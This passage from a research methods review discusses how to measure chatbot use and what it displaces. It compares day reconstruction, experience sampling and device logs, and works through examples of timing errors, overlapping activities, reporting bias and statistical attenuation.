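Miller counts the first three rows as accurate, for a total of nearly 75 per cent. This is fair for many purposes, but displacement research often depends on the details in the third row. In one of Miller's examples, a student reports being "on my phone" during the day and "in my room relaxing" in the evening. Both statements are true, but only the first would help researchers find a chatbot session.

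Accuracy also depended on the activity. Students correctly recalled 87 per cent of their classes and paid work, which have set times, but less than 70 per cent of their relaxation, housework and shopping. Only 37 per cent of reports of relaxation matched exactly. According to research on television, people most readily give up unstructured time for a new medium, so memory may be worst for the activities that chatbots are most likely to displace.

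Ordinary recall could be less accurate than these results suggest, because answering prompts all day may have helped students remember, and they reported the same evening rather than the next day. It could also be more accurate, because some activities that seemed invented may have taken place between prompts, and students had to name one activity for each hour, which left no room for short ones.

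### Remembered feelings

Asking about longer periods can change the answer even when people remember well. In *Capturing Flow Experiences in Everyday Life*, Bartholomeyczik, Knierim and colleagues (2024) asked 38 people in Karlsruhe, almost all of them students, about flow. For three days the participants answered ten random prompts a day about the present moment, and for another three they answered five surveys a day about the previous two hours. They reported flow in 37 per cent of the momentary surveys and 53 per cent of the two-hour ones. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the order of the two methods and the time of day.

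This need not mean that memory exaggerates flow. Someone who was absorbed in work for half an hour could truthfully say yes to a question about the last two hours, but a random prompt would probably miss that half-hour. The average intensity of flow was similar under both methods. Participants also answered a similar share of surveys (84 and 87 per cent), but found the ten daily prompts more disruptive.

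The same approach would help with chatbots. A survey every two hours that asked about any chatbot use since the last one could in principle record every session, whereas six random prompts would record one in 16. But Bartholomeyczik and colleagues asked only for the main task in each two-hour period, and a ten-minute chatbot session would seldom be the main task. Researchers would have to ask about shorter activities too, and they still wouldn't learn exactly when a session took place.

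Day reconstruction measures average feelings better than changes from one moment to the next. Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments, Daily Diaries*, studied 90 adults aged 50 or older for a week. Participants answered six prompts a day, completed a diary every evening and reconstructed one day. Reconstruction gave similar information to the prompts about how positive or negative people generally felt. It was less reliable for how much their feelings varied, and did not give comparable information about more complex patterns. The evening diaries matched the prompts more closely than reconstruction did, but they covered the whole week, while reconstruction covered only one day.

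In two studies, Lucas and colleagues (2020) had participants report on the same moments with both methods (*A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method*). Earlier tests had mostly compared broad averages. Agreement between the methods varied considerably with the kind of comparison. According to Cobb and Gross, Lucas and colleagues concluded that for many common purposes researchers cannot safely assume that the two methods provide the same information. This matters for chatbots because any effect on mood would probably be a small change within one person's day. If the cook feels slightly calmer for 15 minutes after solving her sauce problem, a reconstruction could easily miss it while still giving a good estimate of her average evening.

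People may also fill gaps in memory with beliefs about how an activity ought to feel. *What distinguishes life satisfaction from emotional wellbeing?* raises this concern about day reconstruction in general. It seems especially serious for chatbots, since many people have heard that they are either lonely substitutes for friends or very helpful. Someone who remembers little about a session might base their rating on whichever view they hold rather than on how they felt.

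### Asking about chatbots without pointing at them

Logs are best for recording short, scattered chatbot use, but researchers still need self-reports for most of the activities that chatbot use might displace. *Does Your Smartphone "Know" Your Social Life?* compared phone sensing, experience sampling and day reconstruction among 320 people over two days. The methods agreed well on calls and text messages but only partly on face-to-face contact. Each method also recorded interactions that the others missed, and phone sensing captured little about the quality of those interactions.

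The wording of these questions can influence the answers. If every survey begins by asking about AI, participants may start to notice their chatbot use, cut it down or give the answers they think the researchers want. One possible solution is Kahneman and colleagues' two-envelope method, in which participants divide up the whole day before they learn which details matter. This works fully only once, because by the second day participants know what the envelopes contain. Longer studies therefore need questions that stay neutral even when participants expect them.

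| Question that points at the chatbot | More neutral question |
|---|---|
| How did the chatbot make you feel? | How did you feel just before the prompt? |
| Did you use a chatbot instead of talking to someone? | Who was with you, and were you in contact with anyone else? |
| How long did you use AI yesterday? | When did each episode begin and end, and what did you do during it? |

The first neutral question works best before any question about activities, so that people rate their mood before labelling the moment as time with AI. The second does not require people to guess what they would otherwise have done. Researchers can instead look for displacement by comparing days.

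Kahneman and colleagues' activity list includes the category "computer/internet/email", which would hide chatbot use among everything else people do online. Adding only a chatbot category would make it stand out, so researchers should also list web searches, messages, videos and games separately. Every activity should have the same number of follow-up questions, because if only chatbot use leads to five extra questions, some participants will learn not to report it.

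Researchers cannot hide their interest completely, because participants have to agree to the logging. But researchers who log every app and ask about the whole day can truthfully describe the project as a study of daily life and phone use.

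## Joining app logs to a reconstructed day

Knierim and colleagues logged students' use of social media apps and separately asked the same students when they had experienced flow, the state of effortless absorption. The questions about flow did not mention social media. Their study is a useful model for joining a log to a reconstructed day, although a study of chatbots would have to record much more of the day.

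### Forty students and 56 apps

The researchers recruited 44 university students in Germany who used an Android phone and spent more than 30 minutes a day on social media. From Monday to Friday, the students filled in a survey each morning about the previous evening, another before lunch about the morning, and a third at the end of the working day about the afternoon. The researchers chose these short periods to make recall easier. They excluded four students who completed fewer than 80 per cent of the surveys, leaving 40 students for the analysis.

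Each survey began with a short description of flow and had room for up to six activities that had produced it. For each activity, students gave a start and end time and rated how absorbed they were, how well they knew what to do at each step, and how much they felt in control. They could also leave every line blank. Other questions measured fatigue and "mental readiness", a combined score for mood, motivation and sleepiness.

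Meanwhile, a research app logged the use of 56 other apps. The researchers had to name these in advance, partly to comply with European data protection law. They found 48 of them by asking 27 other students for screenshots of their most-used apps, and added eight popular ones from Google's app store. They counted messaging apps such as WhatsApp as active social media, and apps built around feeds or videos, such as Instagram and YouTube, as passive.

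### Less flow with more social media

The students used social media on their phones for an average of 42 minutes a day, 14 in messaging apps and 28 in feed and video apps. They reported flow 673 times, including 218 times in leisure, 195 in studying and 112 in work. Only 14 reports (2.1 per cent), from eight students, were about social media.

That share is low, but social media also took up little of the day. Forty-two minutes is 4.4 per cent of 16 waking hours, so if flow were equally likely at any time, about 29 of the 673 reports would have been about social media. The students reported roughly half that number. The comparison is rough, because a report could cover ten minutes or three hours, and could be about social media on a laptop, which the log missed.

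The researchers also tested whether flow, fatigue and readiness varied with how much students used social media. They separated within-person effects (differences between periods when a student used social media more or less than usual) from between-person associations (differences between heavier and lighter users).

| Outcome and type of app | Within-person coefficient | Between-person coefficient |
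|---|---|---|
| Flow reports, all social media | −0.531 (p = 0.003) | 0.798 (p = 0.083) |
| Flow reports, messaging apps | −0.375 (p = 0.277) | 1.058 (p = 0.356) |
| Flow reports, feed and video apps | −0.683 (p = 0.002) | 0.892 (p = 0.088) |
| Fatigue, all social media | 0.033 (p = 0.030) | −0.068 (p = 0.168) |
| Readiness, all social media | −0.035 (p = 0.004) | 0.117 (p = 0.009) |

When students used social media more than usual, they reported less flow, slightly more fatigue and lower readiness. The size of the effect on flow is hard to interpret because Knierim and colleagues do not state the unit of use. The coefficient of −0.531 means that each extra unit multiplies the odds of reporting more flow by 0.59. The unit is very unlikely to be one minute, because ten extra minutes would then cut the odds by more than 99 per cent. The coefficient for feeds and videos is statistically significant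 and the one for messaging is not, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that the effects on flow differ.

Heavier social media users had higher readiness on average, but the same person tended to have lower readiness after using social media more than usual, so comparisons between people need to be kept separate from comparisons within one person. The researchers suggest that heavy users may have traits or routines that keep their readiness high. Students reported more flow when their readiness was higher (p < 0.001), while the link between fatigue and flow was weaker (p = 0.059). Because readiness combines mood with motivation and sleepiness, these results cannot show whether mood itself was lower.

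Time of day could explain much of the pattern. Flow was less common in the evening, and social media use increased over the day. The researchers adjusted for the day of the week but dropped time of day from the model because it overlapped too closely with another predictor. The within-person result may therefore partly reflect a difference between afternoons and evenings that would exist even without social media use.

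### What the questions left out

Earlier studies often asked people how much flow they experienced on a particular platform, which encourages them to connect the two. In this study, students named whatever had absorbed them, and their minutes of social media use came from the log. Someone who thinks of Instagram as a waste of time could still leave it out of the flow reports, but that opinion could not change the logged minutes. Separating reports of flow from measurements of use would also help in studies of chatbots.

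Some students may have guessed the topic, because they had to be regular social media users to take part and had installed a tracking app. Embarrassment or poor memory may also have reduced the number of social media reports. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because students reported other entertainment more often. But gaming, for example, had only 26 reports, and it is hard to say how much more often gaming produced flow without knowing how long the students spent on it.

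Knierim and colleagues mention displacement as a possible explanation: students may have scrolled during free time that they would otherwise have spent on a hobby. They cannot test this with their data, because the students reconstructed only episodes of flow. If a student reported only flow from 2:00 to 3:00 that afternoon, half an hour of extra scrolling at another time could have replaced studying, television or a nap. The researchers also did not assign anyone to use more or less social media, so a bad afternoon might have led a student both to scroll more and to experience less flow.

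### One clock for both records

To join a log to a full reconstruction of the day, researchers first have to put both in the same time zone. Participants report local time, but Android logs store each event as the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), without a time zone (Parry and Toth, 2025, *Extracting Meaningful Measures of Smartphone Usage from Android Event Log Data*). One of the paper's examples, 1693312744148, is 12:39 p.m. UTC on 29 August 2023, when it was 2:39 p.m. in Berlin. If researchers didn't convert this timestamp to local time for a participant in Berlin, they would match chatbot use at 2:39 p.m. with what the participant reported doing at 12:39 p.m.

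The research app should record the time zone often, because people travel and clocks change. AwareMind, the Android app built for *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) to combine app times with one-question surveys, records it only once, when the participant logs in. If the participant then flies abroad, later matches between the logs and the reconstructed day could be off by several hours. Starting each day at 4 a.m., as the American Time Use Survey does, also helps, because chatbot use at half past midnight then counts towards the previous evening.

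The log also needs cleaning because Android sometimes records an app as stopping well after the user has left it, which makes two apps appear to be in use at once. Parry and Toth recommend ending one app's time when the next app opens. This removes false overlaps on the phone but leaves real ones, such as using a chatbot while the television is on.

### An evening of studying and television

Suppose a student reports studying from 7:00 to 8:00 and then "watching TV with partner" until 8:30. Her logs contain 18 minutes of chatbot use. To match them, researchers cut each stretch of use wherever it crosses from one episode into the next:

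minutes in an episode = earlier end time − later start time, or zero if the result is negative.

For chatbot use from 7:56 to 8:04, the overlap is 8:00 − 7:56 = 4 minutes with studying and 8:04 − 8:00 = 4 minutes with television. *A Fast and Minimal System to Identify Depression Using Smartphones* (2025) split app use in the same way when it ran from one quarter of the day into the next.

| Logged chatbot use | Device | During studying | During television |
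|---|---|---|---|
| 7:10 to 7:16 | Laptop | 6 minutes | 0 |
| 7:40 to 7:44 | Laptop | 4 minutes | 0 |
| 7:56 to 8:04 | Phone | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total | | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |

The log is accurate to the second, but "8:00" may be a guess. If she really turned on the television at 7:55, she used the chatbot for 8 minutes of the television episode instead of 4. If she turned it on at 8:05, she didn't use the chatbot during television at all. The start time also affects her estimated mood. Say she rated her happiness 3 out of 6 while studying and 5 while watching television. With the same log and ratings, her average happiness during chatbot use would be 3.4 if she turned on the television at 8:00, 3.9 if at 7:55 and 3.0 if at 8:05.

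Errors of this kind are common even when people keep a diary during the day. For *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)* (Harms, Gershuny and colleagues, 2019), adults in Oxfordshire recorded a day in ten-minute slots while a wearable camera took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds. Average times from the diaries and the cameras differed by less than 10 per cent for eight of ten broad activities, but the two records showed the same activity in only 11,898 of 17,125 slots, or 69 per cent. Times that people reconstruct from memory the next day are probably even less accurate.

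Researchers can repeat the analysis with every episode boundary moved five or ten minutes earlier and later, and report how much the results change. A logged phone call can help fix the time of an episode that the participant describes as a call. But researchers shouldn't assume that a participant started watching television when the chatbot closed, because that would rule out any overlap before they had measured it.

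### Two activities at once

The student's evening lasted 90 minutes, but studying, television and chatbot use add up to 108. The United Nations' *Guide to Producing Statistics on Time Use* (2024) describes several ways to handle such overlaps. Analysts can let the total exceed the length of the day, divide the overlapping minutes equally or by weights, or report simultaneous activities separately. Whether a study finds displacement can depend on which method they use.

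| How researchers count the 18 overlapping minutes | Studying | Television | Chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full for both activities | 60 | 30 | 18 | 108 |
| Only for the chatbot | 46 | 26 | 18 | 90 |
| Only for the reported activity | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Half for each | 53 | 28 | 9 | 90 |

If researchers count the overlap only as chatbot use, their counting rule will produce perfect displacement for every participant. Keeping the combinations separate is safer: 46 minutes of studying without a chatbot, 14 of studying with one, 26 of television without a chatbot and 4 of television with one. These add up to 90 minutes, and other researchers can use them to calculate any row of the table.

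The student was with her partner for 30 minutes, and a chatbot was open for four of them. Subtracting those four minutes would wrongly count them as time apart. Researchers interested in attention should report both the total time together and the part of it when a chatbot was open.

Time-use surveys often miss what people do alongside their main activity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018), the American Time Use Survey collects no information on secondary activities except the care of children under 13. *Time-use surveys* (Drago and Stewart, 2010) compared 12,200 of its respondents, who had to volunteer any secondary activities, with 1,148 people in an older survey whose interviewers asked, "What else were you doing?" The first group averaged 0.45 secondary activities a day and the second 8.74. The surveys differed in other ways too, but the gap hardly changed when the researchers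 adjusted for interviewers' experience and respondents' characteristics.

An activity reported as secondary may not have been simultaneous with the main one. Drago and Stewart give the example of someone who stops cooking to answer the phone. This should be reported as cooking, then a call, then more cooking, but it takes less effort to report one long episode of cooking with the call as a secondary activity. The student might likewise report one long episode of studying if she stopped for four minutes to ask a chatbot about a holiday. Those minutes interrupted her studying, unlike six minutes in which the chatbot explained her homework.

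A log can show how long secondary activities lasted, which these surveys measure poorly. The older survey did not ask when secondary activities began and ended, so Drago and Stewart had to assume that each lasted as long as the main activity. Under that assumption, the student used a chatbot for the full 90 minutes, but the log recorded only 18. Secondary activities can add a lot to daily totals. In Harms and colleagues' study, television averaged 64 minutes a day as a main activity, and 101 when they also counted viewing during other activities. The higher figure is approximate, because they counted a whole ten-minute slot if someone watched for only part of it.

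Asking about secondary activities can also change how people report their main ones. In a Norwegian survey that Drago and Stewart discuss, mothers could list only one activity at a time on one day and could add others on the next. They recorded six more minutes of television as a main activity on the first day than on the second. A chatbot study should therefore ask about secondary activities on every reconstructed day or on none. Otherwise, a change in the form could be mistaken for a change in how people spend their time.

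### Matching by episode or by day

Matching by episode shows where the student was, who was with her and what else she was doing when she used the chatbot. Matching by day compares her total chatbot minutes with her total minutes of studying, television, company and sleep. If she misremembers when the television went on, matching by episode may put her chatbot use in the wrong episode. Her daily total of 18 chatbot minutes stays the same, and the error changes only the minutes she reports for studying and television.

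Daily totals are also better for measuring displacement, because a chatbot can change parts of the day when the person isn't using it. If the chatbot helps the student finish her homework 20 minutes early, the extra time goes to a longer evening with her partner or an earlier bedtime. An analysis of only the episodes in which she used the chatbot would miss this.

But totals don't show the order of events. Knierim and colleagues compared social media minutes with flow reports for each survey period. Both records had clock times, but the totals don't show whether a student scrolled before or after an absorbing hour of work. Totals can also hide changes in how people use their phones. *Beyond Screen Time* (Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.57 million app events from 1,972 people and found that one intervention reduced daily phone use but increased the average length of a session.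 Similarly, ten one-minute chatbot sessions and one ten-minute session produce the same daily total, but they may displace different activities.

Researchers should therefore store the individual events and match them to whole days to study displacement, and to episodes to study who the user was with and the setting of each chat. They should be more cautious when studying mood, because a rating of the student's hour of studying covers 46 minutes without the chatbot as well as 14 with it.

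### Changes for a chatbot study

The most important change is to have participants reconstruct every episode from waking to sleeping, including dull ones, and report what else they were doing during each. Splitting the day into three surveys, as Knierim and colleagues did, would still make recall easier, but participants would have to complete the last survey the next morning so that it covers the evening and bedtime. Reconstructing a full day takes much longer than listing flow activities, so researchers could collect app logs every day but ask for reconstructions on only some days. Those days should include weekends, which the flow study left out.

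The study also needs logs from computers. In the invented evening, a phone log would record only 8 of the student's 18 chatbot minutes. Half of those 8 minutes fell while she was watching television with her partner, so she would seem to split her chatbot use evenly between that and studying. With the laptop included, the share during television falls to 22 per cent. Leaving out a device can therefore distort estimates of both how much people use chatbots and what that use displaces.

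Finally, the researchers need to record why participants used the chatbot. At 8:02 the student might have been using it to finish her homework or to ask about an actor on the screen, which she could have asked her partner. The logged times would be the same, but only the second use would suggest functional displacement. Participants could choose a purpose from a short list, such as study, work, everyday information, personal advice, entertainment and company.

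Researchers have used logs to ask such questions in several ways. In *Three Hours a Day* (2015), 14 teenagers left voicemails about their phone use twice a day for two weeks, and researchers later interviewed them about logged use they hadn't mentioned. *A Stimulated Recall Method for the Improved Assessment of Quantity and Quality* (Griffioen, 2020) describes filming students during a ten-minute wait, then watching the recording with them and asking what they did on their phones, why, with whom and how it felt. Only one of the 53 students refused permission to use the video. *Footprint Tracker* (2012) showed people images, locations, calls and messages from their day to help them reconstruct it.

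Showing people the log first may help them remember the day, but their account is then no longer independent of it. A student who sees 18 minutes of chatbot use may add episodes to explain them, and agreement between the two records would then prove little. She should submit her reconstruction before she sees any of the log. The researchers could then ask her what a few stretches of app use that day were for, including several other apps as well as the chatbot.

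## Where self-reported and logged chatbot use disagree

Suppose the student with 18 logged minutes of chatbot use reports that she used a chatbot once that evening, from 7:15 to 7:45, for her homework. Her devices logged three stretches of use, and her conversation history also includes a question about an actor.

| | What she reports | What her records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 30 | 18 |
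| Frequency | Once | Three times |
| Timing | 7:15 to 7:45 | 7:10 to 7:16, 7:40 to 7:44 and 7:56 to 8:04 |
| Purpose | Homework | Homework, then an actor in the series she was watching |

She overstates her minutes and understates how often she used the chatbot. Only 5 of her 18 logged minutes fall within the half hour she reports. She also leaves out the one question she might otherwise have asked her partner. Researchers who compared only total minutes would miss that omission, which matters most for functional displacement.

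### Minutes and visits before chatbots

Most evidence on how accurately people report their technology use comes from studies of phones and social media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons from 44 studies, most of them about phones. The average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

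A correlation doesn't show whether people report too much or too little, because it would be a perfect 1 even if everyone reported twice their real minutes. Parry and colleagues therefore compared average reported use with average logged use in 49 cases. Reported use was within 5 per cent of logged use in only three cases, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Across all the comparisons, reported use was 21 per cent higher than logged use, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 6 per cent lower to 54 per cent higher. Researchers therefore can't correct reported use by subtracting a standard amount.

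People tended to overstate durations and understate counts, such as the number of calls. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and it disappeared when the researchers also accounted for whether a study was about phones or social media.

Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on TikTok in a later study, *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*. They asked users to choose ranges for how many hours a day they spent on the app and how often they used it, then compared 107 people's answers with the viewing histories those people donated, allowing a margin of 25 per cent. About 60 per cent chose the right range for time, and almost all the others chose one that was too high. For frequency, 74 per cent chose the right range, while about 19 people chose one that was too low and 9 chose one that was too high. The evidence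 on frequency is much weaker than the evidence on time because so few people understated it.

Part of the disagreement may come from the logs. TikTok's export lists when someone started each video but not how long they watched it, so Yang and colleagues used the gap before the next video. They usually treated a gap of more than 181 seconds as a break and left out the video before it, which makes the logged time slightly too low. Someone who puts the phone down for four minutes to make tea is counted as starting a new session, although they would probably call it one visit. A short cutoff can therefore make people who report their use accurately appear to overstate their time and understate how often they use the app. Chatbot exports raise the same problem because they leave out reading time.

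### A correlation of 0.329

*Most people rarely use AI, and dark personality traits predict who uses it more* (Dolan, 2025) describes the most direct comparison of self-reported and logged AI use, by McKinley and colleagues (2025). They collected up to 90 days of Google Chrome history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. They asked the public sample how often they used AI, but not how many minutes they spent using it. AI sites made up an average of 0.44 per cent of that group's website visits, and the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.329.

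That correlation is close to the average for older media. It could be this low even if people remembered their use perfectly, for three reasons.

First, the log covers only part of people's chatbot use, because Chrome history misses chatbot apps on phones. Even if everyone reported their total AI use exactly, the reports would correlate with the browser log at only 0.71, assuming that browser use and app use vary equally from person to person and are unrelated. The correlation would be lower if people tended to stick to one or the other. If browser use and app use correlated at about −0.78, perfect reports would correlate with the browser log at 0.329.

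The self-report and the log may also cover different periods. Someone who began using a chatbot every day two weeks ago could truthfully answer "daily", while a 90-day log would show use on only 14 days.

Finally, self-reports and logs may measure different behaviour. A person who has one long conversation a day and a person who opens the site ten times a day could both answer "daily", but their logged visits would differ greatly. Some people may also count AI summaries in search results as using AI, whereas McKinley and colleagues counted visits to a list of AI websites.

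Researchers can reduce these problems by asking only about use that the log records, such as "On how many of the last seven days did you open a chatbot in Chrome on this computer?" They can then ask separately about phones, work computers and assistants inside other apps. Any disagreement between the first answer and the log is more likely to come from memory errors, while the other answers show how much use the log leaves out.

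### What people ask chatbots to do

People may be even less accurate about the purpose of their chatbot use. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people ask chatbots personal questions, defines eight roles that a chatbot can play. In four of them, called oracle roles, the user asks for a judgement (such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?"), a decision or a finished personal message. In the other four, the user asks for help in working something out, such as a list of options or improvements to a draft.

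The researchers asked 52 US adults which of eight chatbot roles they had used and how often. The participants then donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, and an AI model classified each of the 140,834 messages. Only 12 participants correctly named their most frequent role. Random guesses would have produced six or seven correct answers, so the participants did better than chance, but not by much.

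Across the group, asking the chatbot to make a decision ranked third in the self-reports but first in the chat histories. Asking it to explain different points of view ranked second in the self-reports but second from last in the histories. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common, that person ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for other roles.

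The pattern of errors remained when Cheng and colleagues used only messages from the previous six months, the period they had asked about, so a mismatch in periods doesn't explain it. This check was useful because the number of messages each person sent was doubling every year.

However, the way messages were classified may explain some of the disagreement. In a test, the AI model chose the same label as each of two human experts for slightly less than three-quarters of the messages. Participants may also have understood the roles differently. Someone who types "Should I take the job?" may mean it as a way to start thinking, while the model labels it a request for a decision. 92 per cent of participants agreed that the analysis was accurate, but they had already seen its results, so their judgement was not independent.

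These results apply only to personal questions. People can probably recall whether they asked about coding or cooking more easily than whether they asked for a decision or for options. But personal questions matter a great deal for functional displacement, because people also take them to friends and relatives. When a survey asks participants whether they let a chatbot decide things for them, they may report doing so much less than their conversations show.

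Voncken's (2025) Delft master's thesis, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, covers a wider range of tasks. Voncken compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories, but did not link any person's answers to their history.

| Measure | Survey answers compared with ChatGPT histories |
|---|---|
| Minutes per session | Similar |
| Sessions per day | Similar |
| Sessions per week | About 2.5 more |
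| Time of day | Similar |
| Prompts usually one short sentence | 41.7 percentage points less common |
| Prompts usually a short paragraph | 54.2 percentage points more common |
| Uses ChatGPT for coding | 37.5 percentage points less common |
| Uses ChatGPT for languages or translation | 41.7 percentage points less common |
| Median number of task types | 2, against 4 in the histories |

The groups are small, so each person accounts for 4.2 percentage points, and the gap in coding amounts to nine people. The similar minutes are also weak evidence of individual accuracy. If one person uses ChatGPT for 10 minutes and reports 40, while another uses it for 40 and reports 10, the two sets of figures match even though both people are wrong. The differences in tasks may be partly due to differences between the two groups, or to mistakes in Voncken's automatic classification of prompts.

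Still, the differences in prompt length are large, and they may arise because people remember the paragraph that opened a conversation and forget the one-line questions that followed. The student's question about the actor is the kind she would forget. Voncken concludes that surveys easily miss short exchanges and technical ones.

Of these chatbot studies, only Voncken's tests timing, and its categories are broad: work or study hours, evenings, and throughout the day. Someone who remembered a 7:10 p.m. session as happening at 9:00 would still correctly report evening use. These categories are precise enough to describe habits but not to match chatbot use to episodes. Miller's students sometimes put activities at the wrong time even when they reported them the same evening, so researchers should not expect people to place a few minutes of chatbot use correctly the next day.

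### How random error hides an effect

Some people report too much chatbot use and others too little. If these errors are random, meaning that they have nothing to do with real use or with mood, they make any association with reported use look weaker than it is. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. Its size depends on the reliability of the reports, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences in use:

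reliability = variance of real use ÷ (variance of real use + variance of error)

observed slope = true slope × reliability

The slope is the change in an outcome, such as mood, for each extra unit of use. If the log is exact and the errors in the reports are random, reliability is the square of the correlation between reported and logged use. McKinley and colleagues' correlation of 0.329 gives a reliability of about 0.11 (0.329² = 0.108). If each extra unit of use lowered mood by 0.10 points, a study based on these reports would find a fall of only about 0.01 points (0.10 × 0.11).

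Attenuation also makes displacement look smaller than it is. If every minute with a chatbot replaced a minute of television, a reliability of 0.108 would make each reported chatbot minute appear to replace only about 6.5 seconds. This figure is only an illustration, because McKinley and colleagues asked about frequency, and reports of minutes may be more or less reliable.

Reports about a single day can correlate more strongly with logs. Johannes, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Objective, Subjective, and Accurate Reporting of Social Media Use*, asked students every evening how long they had spent on social media on their phones that day. Their answers had a correlation of 0.57 with the phones' records. The students knew that researchers would later see those records, which may have made them pay more attention to their use.

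| Reports | Correlation with the log | Reliability, if the log is exact | A true slope of −0.10 would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of AI use (McKinley and colleagues) | 0.329 | 0.11 | −0.011 |
| Average across digital media (Parry and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.14 | −0.014 |
| Social media time that day (Johannes and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.032 |

Random error shrinks correlations less than slopes, because it multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability. With McKinley and colleagues' figure, a true correlation of −0.10 between AI use and mood would appear as −0.033. Detecting a correlation that small would still take a very large sample.

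These calculations treat the log as exact, but a Chrome history isn't an exact record of all AI use. If both records contain random errors that are unrelated to each other, the squared correlation equals the reliability of the reports multiplied by the reliability of the log. If the log's reliability were 0.5, the reliability of the reports would be about 0.22, twice the earlier figure. The correlation alone can't show which record is less reliable, because it would be the same if the reports were exact and the log had a reliability of 0.11.

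Researchers can correct a slope for attenuation by dividing it by the reliability, but they have to divide its margin of error too, so the correction doesn't recover the lost precision. For example, an estimate of −0.011, plus or minus 0.010, becomes roughly −0.10, plus or minus 0.09.

Random error usually reduces reliability more when researchers compare one person's days than when they compare different people. Suppose errors in recall have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 10 minutes. If real use differs between people with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, reliability is 900 ÷ (900 + 100) = 0.9. If one person's use varies from day to day with a standard deviation of only 10 minutes, reliability is 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.5. Reports good enough to identify heavy users may therefore be poor at identifying a particular person's heavy days.

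### When errors depend on mood

Random error makes a real effect look smaller. An error that depends on mood can create an effect or reverse one, because the covariance between mood and reported use (a measure of how the two vary together) has two parts:

covariance of mood with reported use = covariance of mood with real use + covariance of mood with the reporting error

If errors are unrelated to mood, the last term is zero. Suppose the cook and the student both report their chatbot use accurately on good days but overstate it by half on bad days, perhaps because they feel they have wasted time.

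| Chatbot minutes | Good day | Bad day | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, real use | 20 | 20 | No difference |
| Cook, reported use | 20 | 30 | More use on bad days |
| Student, real use | 25 | 20 | More use on good days |
| Student, reported use | 25 | 30 | More use on bad days |

The reporting error creates an association for the cook and reverses one for the student. Adding participants would not fix this, because their reports would contain the same error. Correcting for attenuation would enlarge these wrong associations.

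Similar errors can distort comparisons between people. Johannes and colleagues give an example in which low conscientiousness leads someone both to overestimate their social media use and to have lower well-being. Social media use would then appear linked to low well-being even if it had no effect.

The researchers looked for such errors in 435 evening surveys that 96 students completed from Monday to Friday. Research assistants copied each day's social media time from the Screen Time record on the students' iPhones. The students tended to report more time than their phones had logged. For a day with no logged use, the model predicted a report of 71 minutes, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 50 to 93. That figure probably overstates the error somewhat, because the researchers left out 11 reports of zero use, and some students may have included time on a laptop or in apps that Apple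 doesn't classify as social media.

The errors in students' self-reports did not clearly depend on how they felt. Students overstated their use by about 3 per cent when they were one point more bored than usual on a seven-point scale, and understated it by about 6 per cent when they were one point more satisfied with their day, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. Students who overstated their use more did not have clearly lower well-being, and neither reported nor logged use was clearly associated with well-being.

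This is somewhat reassuring for studies that ask people about the same day, although a sample of 96 students over five days could reveal only fairly large effects. It is less reassuring for surveys about "typical" use, which may be harder to recall. Two earlier studies cited by Johannes and colleagues found that larger discrepancies between reported and logged use went with more depression but also with higher life satisfaction. The evidence is too mixed for researchers to assume that errors in self-reported chatbot use are unrelated to mood.

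HealthDay's *Greater Generative AI Use Tied to More Depressive Symptoms* (2026) describes a survey of 20,847 US adults in which people who reported using generative AI more had modestly more depressive symptoms. If people misremembered their use at random, the real association is probably stronger than the survey suggests, but it could be weaker or absent if people with depression are more likely to overstate their use. Researchers can't tell from the survey alone which is the case.

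Logs can have the same fault. If the student uses a chatbot on her laptop on good days and on her phone in bed on bad ones, a laptop log will wrongly show that she uses it less when she feels low. An experiment could also be biased if people who are asked to give up chatbots under-report how much they still use them.

Displacement studies face another risk when all the minutes come from one reconstruction of the day. The total is fixed, as in Hall and colleagues' diary, so a participant who overstates chatbot use by 20 minutes also understates other activities by the same amount. Taking the chatbot minutes from a log prevents this error.

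### Which record to use

The better record depends on the question.

| Question | Record to rely on | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How many minutes? | A log of the app or page on the screen | Whether it covers every device, and whether anyone was looking |
| How often? | A log or message history | Whether the result changes with the limit between sessions |
| At what time? | A log or message history | Whether the participant also used a device or account that it misses |
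| What did the person ask for? | The conversation itself | Whether human readers agree with the automatic labels |
| Why did they ask a chatbot and not a person? | The participant's report | Whether the question suggests an answer |
| Who was there, and how did they feel? | The participant's report | Whether they gave it before seeing the log |

Surveys about chatbot use are still useful for recruitment. Most of the TikTok users chose roughly the right range for how long and how often they used the app, so a short question with broad answer ranges should help researchers find heavy chatbot users, whose use they can then log.

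The direction of a disagreement between the two records can help identify its cause, so researchers shouldn't simply average them or always trust the log. If a participant reports chatbot use on days when the log shows none, the log may be missing a phone, a work computer or an assistant inside another app. If the log shows use that the participant doesn't report, they may have forgotten a short session or left a page open. Researchers can ask about a few of these cases in their follow-up questions about the log, and keep the original answers alongside any corrections. They would then know, for example, that the student forgot her question about the actor, and could ask whether she would otherwise have asked her partner.

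## Estimating which activities chatbot time replaces

If the student says she would have asked her partner about the actor, researchers learn what one question may have replaced. To find out what chatbots replace in general, they have to compare many days that differ in chatbot use. The fixed length of a day limits the answers they can get.

### Ten minutes of a 24-hour day

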